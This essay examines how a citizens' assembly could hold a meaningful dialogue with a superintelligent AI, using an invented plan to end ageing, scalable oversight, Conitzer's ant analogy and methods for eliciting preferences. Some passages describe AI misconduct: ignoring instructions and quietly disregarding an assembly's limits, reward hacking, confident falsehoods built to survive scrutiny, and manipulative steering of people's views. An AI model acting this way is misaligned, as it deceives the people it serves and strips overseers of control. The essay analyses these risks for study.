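# Keeping a meaningful dialogue between humans and superintelligent AI about the world people want

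## What the dialogue is for and why the capability gap matters

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Carlsmith points out in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* that it need not be the most powerful system possible. Such a system could perhaps cure diseases or end poverty if people let it, so it would matter a great deal what they asked it for. One way to ask is through a continuing dialogue: people say what kind of world they want, the system sets out options and their likely consequences, and people revise their answers as they learn. No one has yet held this dialogue with a superintelligence, so the evidence from theory, philosophy and experiments with present models is indirect.

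The dialogue could continue but mean very little. People might answer every question without being able to follow the options, check the explanations or notice that the system was shaping their answers.

In an invented case, a country calls a citizens' assembly of 100 people drawn by lot to consider a plan to end ageing, drafted by a superintelligent AI. The plan proposes treatments that would halt the body's decline in adulthood, an order in which people would receive them, and new rules for pensions, careers and births. It is many thousands of pages long. No member could have written it, or could find a subtle mistake in it just by reading it through. The assembly has to decide whether the plan should go ahead, and in what form. Its main work is deliberation, which means weighing reasons, alone or together, to work out what to want and do.

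### Why one set of instructions is not enough

The country could skip the assembly and give the AI a single instruction to end ageing safely and fairly. That would leave open whether people may refuse the treatment and then accept it at 90, or whether a judge with a lifetime appointment would serve for 300 years. Most people have no view on these questions because nothing in their lives has raised them. More careful drafting would help, but a longer instruction would cover only the questions its drafters thought of.

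Wants also conflict, often within one person. A member may want her parents to go on living and also want her children to find work in a country where nobody retires. "Fairly" could mean treating the oldest first, since they have the least time, or holding a lottery. An AI with only the one-line instruction would have to settle such conflicts itself, and people would learn its decisions from the results.

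What people want changes as they learn. Someone who likes a plan may turn against it when she learns that it works only if births fall steeply, then support it again after a week spent caring for a relative with dementia. A fixed instruction would hold her to the view she had when she gave it.

An AI could instead be told to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, and then do that. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue against a similar proposal about who should set the direction of scientific research. They grant for the sake of argument that an AI could predict perfectly what people value, but deny that this would settle what people should pursue. Values "are not fixed facts waiting to be discovered", they argue, because a community forms them partly by deliberating. They compare this to an election, where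 announcing the winner would not replace the vote even if an AI could forecast the result with certainty, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

The analogy is more convincing about authority than about outcomes. A patient dying of a disease of old age might reasonably prefer getting an accurate forecast of the assembly's verdict today to waiting two years for the verdict itself. Heidari and Mohseni concede part of this. They would let people delegate many routine choices and, when the stakes are exceptional, let a community decide democratically that research should put speed ahead of understanding. That leaves a case for dialogue on the large questions, surely including whether to end ageing. They also argue, more practically, that human direction provides a check that doesn't depend on the AI being judged. If people never deliberated for themselves,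 nobody could find out whether the AI's forecasts of their conclusions were accurate.

### The capability gap at the end of 2026

The capability gap is the difference in ability between an AI system and the person or model that must judge it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as this gap widens, especially when the system works at machine scale and speed. They give the example of a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The person sees the move but not the reasons for it. A game of Go at least ends with a score, whereas the plan to end ageing would produce nothing comparable until decades after the vote. Shah and colleagues also describe a worse case, in which a system gives confident answers that it could recognise as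 false but that survive human scrutiny. More careful reading would not help the overseer in that case.

Scalable oversight methods let a weaker judge evaluate a stronger system, usually with help from AI. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as how to give a system accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time. Shah and colleagues, who prefer the term "amplified oversight", aim for a verdict as good as one from a person who understood all the system's reasons and could reflect on them without limit. In debate, a prominent method, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Any of these methods may work in some cases and fail in others. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites research by Engels and colleagues, who treat success as a probability and study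 how it varies with the capability gap between judge and system.

The capability gap is already large in some fields. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Also on 20 November, the evaluation organisation METR updated its "time horizons", which measure the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. The original chart showed this length doubling every four months. For the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that take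 people far longer, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The doubling rate is more certain than the exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long humans take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

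The Riemann proof is also an early example of the position the assembly would be in. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is probably longer than all the Lean code humans had ever written. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published no conventional paper because written versions ran past 250,000 pages, and notes that the checks establish the result without explaining it. Heidari and Mohseni call a finding "verified" when accepted methods have confirmed it, and "understood" only when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. Mathematicians now have a verified proof and expect to spend years turning it into an understood one, but an assembly with a vote next month would not have that much time.

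### What would happen and whether people want it

Most questions about the future have a factual part and a value part. One example is whether people over 70 should get a treatment first. The factual part includes how many lives this would save, what it would cost and how long a 40-year-old would wait, all of which may be hard to establish. The value part is whether people want a society that makes the 40-year-old wait.

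Facts can sometimes be checked independently of the AI that supplied them, most fully in mathematics. The checkers that passed the Riemann proof came from several sources, were written in different programming languages, and ran on an inert copy of the proof so that hidden malicious code could not interfere. In medicine, clinical trials can show that a treatment works before anyone knows why, and an economist can recompute a pension forecast from published data. But much of the ageing plan could not be checked in these ways. No trial can show within the life of an assembly what a country is like after two centuries without old age. Some factual claims therefore can't be checked in time, and the assembly would need to know which claims have passed a test and which rest on the AI's word.

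The value part has no agreed list of correct answers against which to mark a member who would rather have more births than longer lives. Philosophers disagree about whether moral truths exist, and even if they do, people don't agree on what they are. This limits what scalable oversight can offer. Buhl and colleagues restrict their argument for debate to conceptual and empirical questions in AI research and explicitly exclude questions that involve value judgements.

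AI progress so far follows a similar pattern. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, attributes the fast gains in coding and mathematics to training on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Models did worse on METR's tasks that call for judgement. They were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. This offers little comfort, because models may catch up on these tasks as they have on others. Even then, there will be no answer key, because that doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

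People can still be wrong about values. A member may back the plan because she falsely believes it leaves births unchanged. She may want two things she can't have together, or hold a view she would drop after an hour's thought. Questions of fact and value can also overlap. Heidari and Mohseni observe that choosing how much evidence is enough can be a value judgement when a mistake would have serious consequences. The assembly should decide how many deaths per million are acceptable before the AI reports that the treatment is "safe", because the report depends on that judgement.

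### Four conditions for a meaningful dialogue

A dialogue between humans and superintelligent AI is meaningful when people understand the options, can detect errors, form their own views, and give answers that change what happens.

A member needs more than a summary to understand the plan. She understands it well enough to vote on it when she can say in her own words what would change, for whom, and what the plan assumes. Detecting errors takes a further ability. Heidari and Mohseni distinguish comprehension, the ability to explain a claim along with its assumptions and limits, from critical assessment, the ability to challenge the claim and reject it if necessary. They think heavy reliance on AI weakens critical assessment more readily than comprehension. They also ask that a community keep its skills without depending wholly on one AI system. A single assembly might hardly notice the loss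 of those skills, but the tenth, advised by biologists who had learned their whole subject from the AI, would be much less able than the first to catch the AI's mistakes.

Members could meet both of these conditions and still hold views that are not really theirs. For example, the AI could say only true things but choose their order and emphasis to persuade members, more skillfully than any human speaker could. Roughly, members' views are their own if they would stand by them after seeing how they came to hold them.

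People need the power to refuse if their answers are to change what happens. Heidari and Mohseni ask that people have real authority to reject an AI's proposals, state their reasons for the ones they adopt, and make any overrides openly so that others can contest those too. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025), on using AI to imagine possible futures, goes a little further and says people should be able to question, contradict or reshape what the AI foresees. An assembly that can send back one chapter of a plan for changes, such as the chapter on births, has much more say than one that can only accept or refuse the whole plan.

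The invented assembly goes through seven steps, each in service of one or more of these conditions:

1. Members choose which questions they will answer themselves and which they will leave to experts or to the AI.
2. They find out what they want, first one by one and then as a group.
3. The AI explains the plan, and members check the explanations.
4. Two AI systems debate the disputed claims in front of them.
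5. The organisers measure how far the AI has moved members' views, and set limits on it.
6. Members look for steering even where every statement the AI made was true.
7. They decide when the AI must stop and wait for a human decision, since it works far faster than an assembly can meet.

### If the AI does not follow the outcome

All of this assumes that the AI at least partly follows the outcome of the dialogue. Carlsmith's list of ways an AI could "go rogue" includes ignoring human instructions and manipulating users. If such behaviour spreads far enough and nobody manages to correct it, he writes, these AIs would hold most of the power on Earth and people would be "sidelined, or dead". The assembly's vote would then only record its members' opinions. Partial compliance would be less dramatic but more confusing. An AI might respect the assembly's order of treatment but quietly disregard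 its limits on the programme, and members would have to find out which of their decisions had taken effect.

The capability gap would matter even if the problem of rogue AI were solved, because people who cannot find the errors in an AI's plan cannot contest it, even if the AI is perfectly cooperative. Some people think the gap makes meaningful dialogue impossible. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, records four speakers arguing that a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings, so humans cannot control it, negotiate with it or contest what it does. The argument moves rather quickly from what such an entity could do to what it would do. An AI that aims to carry out people's decisions has no reason to exploit them, so the assumption of at least partial compliance addresses that part of the argument.

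The assembly might also vote to give up its say, for instance by letting the AI run the ageing programme for 50 years without consulting anyone. Carlsmith does not count voluntary transfers of power as loss of control, and such a vote could be a legitimate outcome of the dialogue. But he warns that handing over power makes later rogue behaviour more effective. An AI that already ran the clinics and the pension system could much more easily ignore the next assembly.

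## Choosing which questions people answer themselves

The assembly's first job is to choose which questions its members will answer themselves. The simplest rule, which gives questions of value to people and questions of fact to the AI, works only if members can understand the options they are judging. A superintelligence might find options for which people have no concepts. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025) that this is likely, and that even an obedient superintelligence would then be hard to instruct sensibly.

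### Conitzer's ant-aligned humans

Conitzer is human, so he can't give an example of an option that no human could have dreamed of, and he uses an analogy instead. He imagines that ants have aligned humans with their interests, so that humans do what the ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts. He assumes that the alignment works and asks only whether it would serve the ants well. He explores different designs through seven short "memoirs" by ant-aligned humans. In four of them, an infection kills large numbers of ants.

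In the first design, humans have a fixed list of tasks. They build bridges for their colony, spear anteaters and do nothing else. Ants have concepts for all of this work, but when the ants start dying, the humans don't know why because they never developed a theory of disease. In another memoir, humans are allowed to study the world in their spare time. They identify a fungus as the cause but keep building bridges, perhaps because the ants' rules forbid acting on theories that ants can't understand.

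An open-ended reward lets humans choose their own methods. In this memoir, they get satisfaction from killing anteaters close to a colony, so they farm anteaters across much of the land, drop them beside colonies and spear them. Some of the anteaters eat many ants first. This is reward hacking, which means learning to score well without doing the task well. Conitzer points out that the ants could not have foreseen the farms, and could not understand them even if someone explained them afterwards, whereas stories about reward hacking usually suggest that the designers should have seen it coming.

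If humans may only give advice, there are no farms. Humans can tell the ants where food and predators are, which helps a little, but they can't explain infectious disease to an ant. A looser rule allows any action that ants would recognise, whatever the reason behind it. Humans can then lead infected ants away from the colony, which slows the fungus, but they can't use an antifungal drug because it is too far beyond anything ants know. Conitzer doubts that even this rule is safe, since humans might lead ants towards anteaters in order to then rescue the ants.

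Another design protects certain "sacred concepts" and lets everything else change. Humans may not alter or move the Ant Hill, but they may do anything else to keep ants safe. They fill Mars with laboratories, guard against new diseases and spread through the galaxy, while the ants stay on Earth without knowing what a planet is. The ants are safer than in any other memoir. They might have liked living in slightly different hills on other planets, but the design permanently rules that out.

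In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides they would want to travel at near light speed so they could watch other colonies develop quickly. This design rules out no options. But Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand such a journey would no longer be much like an ant. The Council might fall back on maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be relying on its own view of what is good for ants.

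Designs that keep humans within the ants' understanding leave the colonies unprotected from the fungus. Designs that let humans go further could save the colonies, but the ants could not tell a laboratory from an anteater farm. As thought experiments, the memoirs can show that each design has a drawback, but not how serious it would be for people. For example, a rule that the AI may change nothing essential about the human body would work like the sacred Ant Hill. It would protect the assembly's members from changes they would hate, but it might also rule out a treatment they would have welcomed. Conitzer accepts that people might reasonably settle for a limited design, as long as they acknowledge its limits.

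### How much people are like ants

The analogy leaves out much of what distinguishes people from ants. An ant can't learn what a fungus is. Most people in 1800 had no concept of a germ, but their descendants learned it at school with much the same brains. Mathematics lets people reason about things they can't picture, and institutions let them rely on knowledge that no single person has. People can also understand a result without knowing how anyone reached it. The four-colour theorem, for example, says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. This is easy to understand, although the theorem's 1976 proof relied on computer checks too long for a person to follow. Similarly, a member can want an end to dementia without knowing how the treatment works.

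Conitzer finds the reply from language and culture fairly plausible. But it succeeds only if people can eventually learn everything important, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. His example is quantum physics, which people still struggle to understand intuitively a century after its discovery. The example is weaker than it looks, because physicists can still calculate with the theory and engineers build lasers with it. A lack of intuitive understanding may matter more for values, since a person probably needs more than a correct equation to know whether she wants something.

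People have a long record of learning new concepts, but it doesn't show whether they can learn every concept, because any they couldn't learn would be missing from it. Even if people could learn each new concept individually, a superintelligence might produce concepts faster than anyone could teach them.

Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers imagine a smaller gap, with AI that understands each subject about as well as a gifted person could after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully, with effort and help. He finds it more realistic that an AI would far outdo people in some respects, such as speed or engineering, and understand less than they do in others. It could also be a shallow but very effective imitator of people, or it could lack superintelligence itself but be able to build a system that has it. Or it could surpass people intellectually but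 have no access to what being human is like, much as a colour scientist raised in a black-and-white room doesn't know what it is like to see red. In that case, there would be good reason to keep asking people, because they would have information that the AI needed and could not work out for itself.

But some people do mean a gap as wide as the one between humans and ants. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that picturing an Einstein in every field understates the gap. He compares it to the one between an average human and a mouse or an ant.

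The analogy works best when an option's whole appeal lies in something people can't conceive of, and worst when the option is a new way to get something they already want. Most of the ageing plan offers new ways to get more years of good health, which people already want. But a country where nobody grows old might also develop ways of living that nobody can now imagine, and Conitzer's warning applies to those.

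### Four levels of decision

People who can't judge every option can still choose particular outcomes, set general principles, set up procedures, or give the AI a mandate to interpret their wishes.

Members of an assembly must understand the alternatives and their main consequences to choose a particular outcome, such as treating people over 70 first. Choosing outcomes directly lets members keep the most control, but only over options that someone has managed to describe to them, and an assembly has time for only a few such choices.

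A general principle, such as "nobody may be forced to take the treatment", covers cases that nobody has thought of yet. Members don't have to understand those cases, but they need a fair idea of what the principle would allow and forbid. They lose any good option that happens to break it. They also give up control over how it applies, because the AI has to interpret the words and decide, for example, whether it counts as force if an employer hires only treated people.

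*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, proposes accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules as a minimum set of principles. It argues that almost any goal needs these to succeed, so people can agree on them without first agreeing on ultimate values. The AI would have to follow them even when they conflicted with its best estimate of what people would want on reflection. For example, it would have to tell the truth even if it concluded that a wiser humanity would approve of a kind deception. These principles are a sensible minimum, but they would leave nearly all of the ageing plan undecided.

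When members choose a procedure, they settle who will decide, how, and who can reverse the result. They need to understand these rules but not the options, and in exchange they give up any guarantee about the outcome. The philosopher William MacAskill defends this approach for the future as a whole in *Better Futures* (2025). He thinks it would be a great mistake to commit now to one vision, because people have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. He recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome. It would probably have a very low risk of catastrophe, many moral views, many options still open, and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* describes one version, a "long reflection" in which people who are safe from calamity debate what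 a good life is.

The obvious objection to an assembly on ageing is that people die while others reflect. The people who later use a procedure may also be as baffled by the options as its founders were, though they can at least use whatever they have learned by then.

Under a mandate to interpret, the AI works out what people would want and acts on it. Members need to understand how it reaches its answers and how they can stop it, but they don't need to understand the answers. They give up the most under this kind of mandate, because the AI reaches the conclusion for them. Small mandates are hard to avoid, since an AI has to interpret even a plain instruction to treat people "fairly". Most philosophical work has been about very large mandates.

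### Working out what people would want

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general approach indirect normativity. He argued for it because people may not know what they truly want or what is in their interest. *Superintelligence 14*, from an online reading group on the book, describes the method as specifying how to determine what people value, which leaves the hard intellectual work to the AI.

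The best-known version is older and comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his "volition", roughly what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

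Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to all of humanity. An AI would estimate what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. The strength and consistency of a wish would count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent.

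Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, "muddle" is how far it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard the result would be to explain to the person as she is now. As these grow, the AI should become reluctant to cause things well before it becomes reluctant to prevent them. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

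Yudkowsky presents the essay as provisional and revises it as he goes. He comes to doubt that rules like this one belong in the AI's starting design, because they might make the design too hard to replace. The AI's first task would be to ask what people would want in place of that design. If their wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop safely rather than guess. He also considers a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

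This leaves people very little to do. Yudkowsky even suspects that an AI would do harm by arguing with humanity or showing its reasoning, because people should invent their own philosophies. But an assembly that can't see the AI's reasoning can't find mistakes in it. He would allow a human helper far less freedom than the AI. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of interfering for someone's own good. An AI might extrapolate better, but the assembly would need a way to check whether it did.

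### Whether there is one answer to find

Conitzer's doubt about the ant Council also applies to people. If a member would have to become a very different person to understand an option, it is unclear why that person's verdict should bind her. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its ideal world, made of patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines, and can only tell him that this is "kind of like happiness". Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or gone wrong.

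The result may also depend on the path the idealisation takes. In another of his examples, a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Whether she "really" values egoism then depends on whether her idealised self reads the book. Her present attitudes may not settle whether it should, because she may be torn or mistaken about that too. She can't appeal to her idealised attitudes without first saying which idealisation she means. Asking whether she would approve of a process afterwards doesn't help either, since successful brainwashing would pass that test.

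Paths could diverge further for groups. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. People who start together and walk 10 metres in any direction are still close, but after 100 miles, small differences in direction have taken them far apart. They argue that present agreement on goods such as health may be misleading, because health serves almost every goal. Someone who cares about pleasure and someone who cares about satisfying preferences would both vote to end dementia, but they might want very different things from the next 500 years. Superintelligent advice wouldn't necessarily lead them to agree, even if it corrected every factual mistake.

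*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the objection more basic by arguing that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, including with AI, so there is no fixed target to extrapolate. If that is right, an AI that chose which experiences people had on the way to their idealised views could largely choose those views too.

When it is unpredictable how people's wishes will develop, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. He also accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent. But spread, his term for the unpredictability of people's wishes, measures uncertainty within only one method of extrapolation. Two reasonable methods could each give a confident answer and still disagree. He allows for that, and would accept any of several stable results as long as it produced a good place to live, but this may not satisfy people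 who would have preferred one of the others.

A more modest reply is that a person's idealised selves could disagree about a lot and still agree on some things. Carlsmith thinks that few of his idealised selves would want to fill the world with helium or eat as many bricks as possible, so devoting his life to either would be a mistake. This supports using extrapolation mainly for warnings, as Yudkowsky's cheesecake example does.

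If moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts whatever anyone thinks, there is more reason to hope that people's moral views will converge, because careful reasoners might all be discovering the same facts. Conitzer says that a realist may feel more comfortable leaving decisions to a superintelligence, but asks whether people would accept it if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out in favour of a society of lizards. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* argues that without moral facts, there is little reason to expect different ways of reflecting to reach the same conclusions. Nobody has settled whether realism is true, so an assembly would be unwise to rely on it.

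Carlsmith treats idealised selves as advisers without final authority. He argues that people partly create their values by choosing, so no hypothetical self can do all the choosing for them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a single coherent endpoint. The assembly could therefore ask the AI to extrapolate members' wishes in several ways and report where the results differ. Members would have a strong reason to reconsider any part of the plan that conflicted with all the results, and where the results differed, they would know that the choice was still open.

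### The assembly's questions about ageing

A reasonable rule is to decide particular outcomes where members can understand them, and to move to principles or procedures where they can't. The assembly might sort its questions like this:

| Question | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should the oldest people get the treatment first, or should there be a lottery? | Particular outcome | Members can picture both results, and the choice turns on what they value. |
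| How many deaths per million are acceptable? | Particular outcome | Experts can estimate the risk, but not how much risk people should accept. |
| May people refuse the treatment, or stop it later? | General principle | The answer should also cover treatments that nobody has invented yet. |
| How many births should the country allow in a century's time? | Procedure | Nobody can check forecasts that far ahead, and the people alive then should have a say. |
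| Who can pause the programme, and on what grounds? | Procedure | Members can't list every future reason for a pause, but they can choose who judges it. |
| In what order should clinics open? | Mandate within set principles | Few members have a view, and the country can correct mistakes. |
| What will people want after 300 years of life? | Mandate to advise only | Nobody has the experience to answer, and different extrapolations may disagree. |

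Some of these placements are debatable. A 30-year-old member who wants children needs an answer about births now, so the assembly might set a limit for the next ten years and leave later limits to a procedure. Members may also put too much under general principles because principles are quicker to agree on. Adopting a principle probably doesn't decide much if members can't say what it would mean for two or three actual people.

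The hardest case for the assembly would be an option that the AI says is very good but can't explain. Members who refuse it might lose as much as the ants did without the antifungal, but accepting it might leave them with the equivalent of an anteater farm, perhaps without their ever realising it. If a few volunteers can try the option and undo it, members would learn something from a trial, provided they can recognise a bad result. If it can't be undone, they would do better to wait until someone can explain more of it, although some people would die of old age in the meantime.

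## Finding out what people want, one by one and in groups

Once the assembly has chosen its questions, it has to find out what its members want. This is called elicitation, and it can be done through questions, choices or conversation. Members could fill in a survey, talk with an AI interviewer, or answer a few questions that an AI picks to learn as much as possible from their answers. The method matters because the same person can answer differently depending on how they are asked.

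### Surveys and AI-run interviews

Everyone who takes a fixed survey gets identically worded questions, so the answers are easy to compare. For one such survey, the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and weighted the results to match the population. Respondents picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48 percent included curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's. Given a list of 20 possible harms, 64 percent said they worried about job losses and 56 percent about people losing the ability to think for themselves.

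A survey of this kind misses any answer left off its list. An open conversation can pick up such answers, but until recently each conversation needed a human interviewer. In one week of December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to an AI interviewer, a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers 80,508 of these interviews, in 70 languages and 159 countries. The interviewer asked a set list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to each answer. Claude then sorted each person's main want into one category and their worries into as many as applied.

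The largest group, 18.8 percent, wanted AI to take over routine tasks so they could do better work. Another 13.7 percent wanted help with personal growth or wellbeing, and 11.1 percent wanted more free time. A further 9.4 percent mainly wanted a change to society, such as curing disease.

That looks very different from the survey's 48 percent, but the two don't contradict each other, because the interviews reached Claude users around the world and counted one want per person, whereas the survey reached the American public and counted three. The wording probably mattered too, since the interviewer asked what AI would do "for you" if you could wave a magic wand, which invites a personal answer. Similarly, an assembly might hear about time with grandchildren if it asked members what the ageing plan should do for them, but about dementia and pensions if it asked what the plan should do for the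 country. Lists also prompt people to choose concerns they might not raise themselves. Only 17 percent of interviewees raised the worry that AI weakens people's thinking, while 56 percent of survey respondents chose a similar item.

Follow-up questions are the main advantage of an interview. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what greater productivity would make possible, they talked about their families. A survey might have recorded only that they wanted faster email. The interviews also showed conflicts within individuals. People who valued emotional support from AI were about three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

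Anthropic acknowledges that its interviewees already found Claude useful enough to keep using it, and that the interviewer asked about hopes before fears. Claude also did the interviewing, most of the sorting and the first selection of quotations, so if it misunderstands a certain kind of person, the same misunderstanding could affect every stage. An assembly could check for this by having people read and sort a random sample of the transcripts.

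Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) looks at how its users are doing rather than what they want, but it shows how results can depend on the method. According to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and returned to 624 of them half a year later. In interviews about skills, 80 percent said they had improved a skill or learned a new one. But when the returning users rated their own competence on a fixed scale, the average fell from 4.21 to 4.12. Both results could be right, since someone can learn to build an app and still feel less capable overall.

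### Choosing the most informative question

A person might answer 20 questions carefully, but not 2,000. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by how much information it is expected to provide, and an AI can choose questions in the same way. The AI starts with several hypotheses about a person's values, gives each a probability, and then asks the question whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most.

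Suppose the AI has two equally likely hypotheses about a member. Either she thinks the treatment should go first to the people with the least time left, or she thinks everyone should have an equal chance. If one hypothesis has probability *p*, the AI's uncertainty in bits is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, and it falls to zero as the AI becomes certain.

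The AI could ask her whether a 30-year-old should have the same chance as an 85-year-old in a lottery for the treatment. Say that a believer in equal chances would answer yes 90 percent of the time, and someone who favours those with the least time would answer yes 10 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a yes raises the probability that she believes in equal chances from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

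A "no" lowers the probability to 0.1. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is H(0.9), or 0.47 bits, so the AI has gained 0.53 bits from the answer.

It could instead ask whether the first clinics should open in cities. If one kind of member would say yes 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, an answer moves the probability only to 0.6 or 0.4. The remaining uncertainty is 0.97 bits, so the gain is 0.03 bits. The lottery question is about 18 times as informative.

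Repeating a good question in another form soon becomes less useful. A second, independent question with the same 90/10 split would add only about 0.21 bits, because the AI is already fairly sure of the answer. It would often learn more by moving to another subject. It would learn almost nothing from a question that almost everyone answers the same way, such as whether they want to stay healthy, however important health is to them.

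These gains depend on the list of hypotheses including the right one. A member might think that parents of young children should go first, while the AI is considering only equal chances and one other hypothesis. It could then become confident that she believes in equal chances, because that fits her answers better than the alternative. This is a good reason to start with an open conversation, which can turn up hypotheses nobody had thought of, and then use informative questions to choose between them.

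### When asking changes the answer

The calculation also assumes that the member had a stable preference before anyone asked, and that asking left it unchanged. Suppose the AI words the lottery question so persuasively that 90 percent of members say yes whatever they believed before. The answers then carry no information about their earlier views, so the true gain is zero. But an AI still using the 90/10 and 10/90 figures would become 90 percent confident after every yes. If the wording had also changed members' minds, their later answers would match the AI's forecasts and confirm its conclusion, partly because its own question had shaped their views.

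People's preferences can depend on how they are asked. In *Reversals of preferences between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. People often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. It is hard to say which answer shows what they really wanted. A common explanation is that people partly construct a preference when they need one, and that asking for a price draws their attention to the size of the prize.

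AI can influence the views people form as they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. People with an assistant favoured its side more, both in their writing and in a later attitude survey. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found similar shifts on other public issues in a follow-up with 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it before or after they wrote did not remove the effect. The assistant also shifted people's views more than similar suggestions shown as fixed text.

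The researchers deliberately made these assistants one-sided, so the studies don't show how much an interviewer designed to be neutral would change people's opinions. But they do show that putting an opinion into words with an AI's help can change it. This is a problem for any scheme in which AI helps members express themselves, and less articulate members might want that help most. As a precaution, members could first write down an answer on their own, even a clumsy one, to compare with what they say later.

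Some preferences are harder to change. A member who dreads dementia will probably say so however the question is asked. Construction is likely to matter more for questions that people have never faced, and a country without old age raises many of those. Organisers can look for it by randomly giving members different wordings or orders of questions. With only 50 members per version, though, answers would have to differ by about 20 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance, so organisers would do better to test the wordings on a larger sample of the public first. Such a test can show that the wording or order changed people's answers, but organisers would need a further argument to decide whether that influence was illegitimate, because changing one's mind is also part of deliberation.

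### The moral graph

When people's values change as they think, we can ask them which changes they regard as improvements. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) do this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*. A chatbot asks each participant how an AI should respond in a difficult situation, such as when a girl asks for advice about an abortion. It then asks what the participant would pay attention to when making such a choice, and summarises the answer on a "values card".

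Participants next read short stories in which someone moves from one of these values to another, and say whether that person has become wiser. When enough of them agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one. These arrows form the moral graph, and the values they tend to lead to count as the wisest for that situation. For the ageing plan, one card might be about giving parents as many years as possible, and another about making sure nobody feels obliged to go on living. Members would judge whether moving from the first to the second made someone wiser, less wise or neither.

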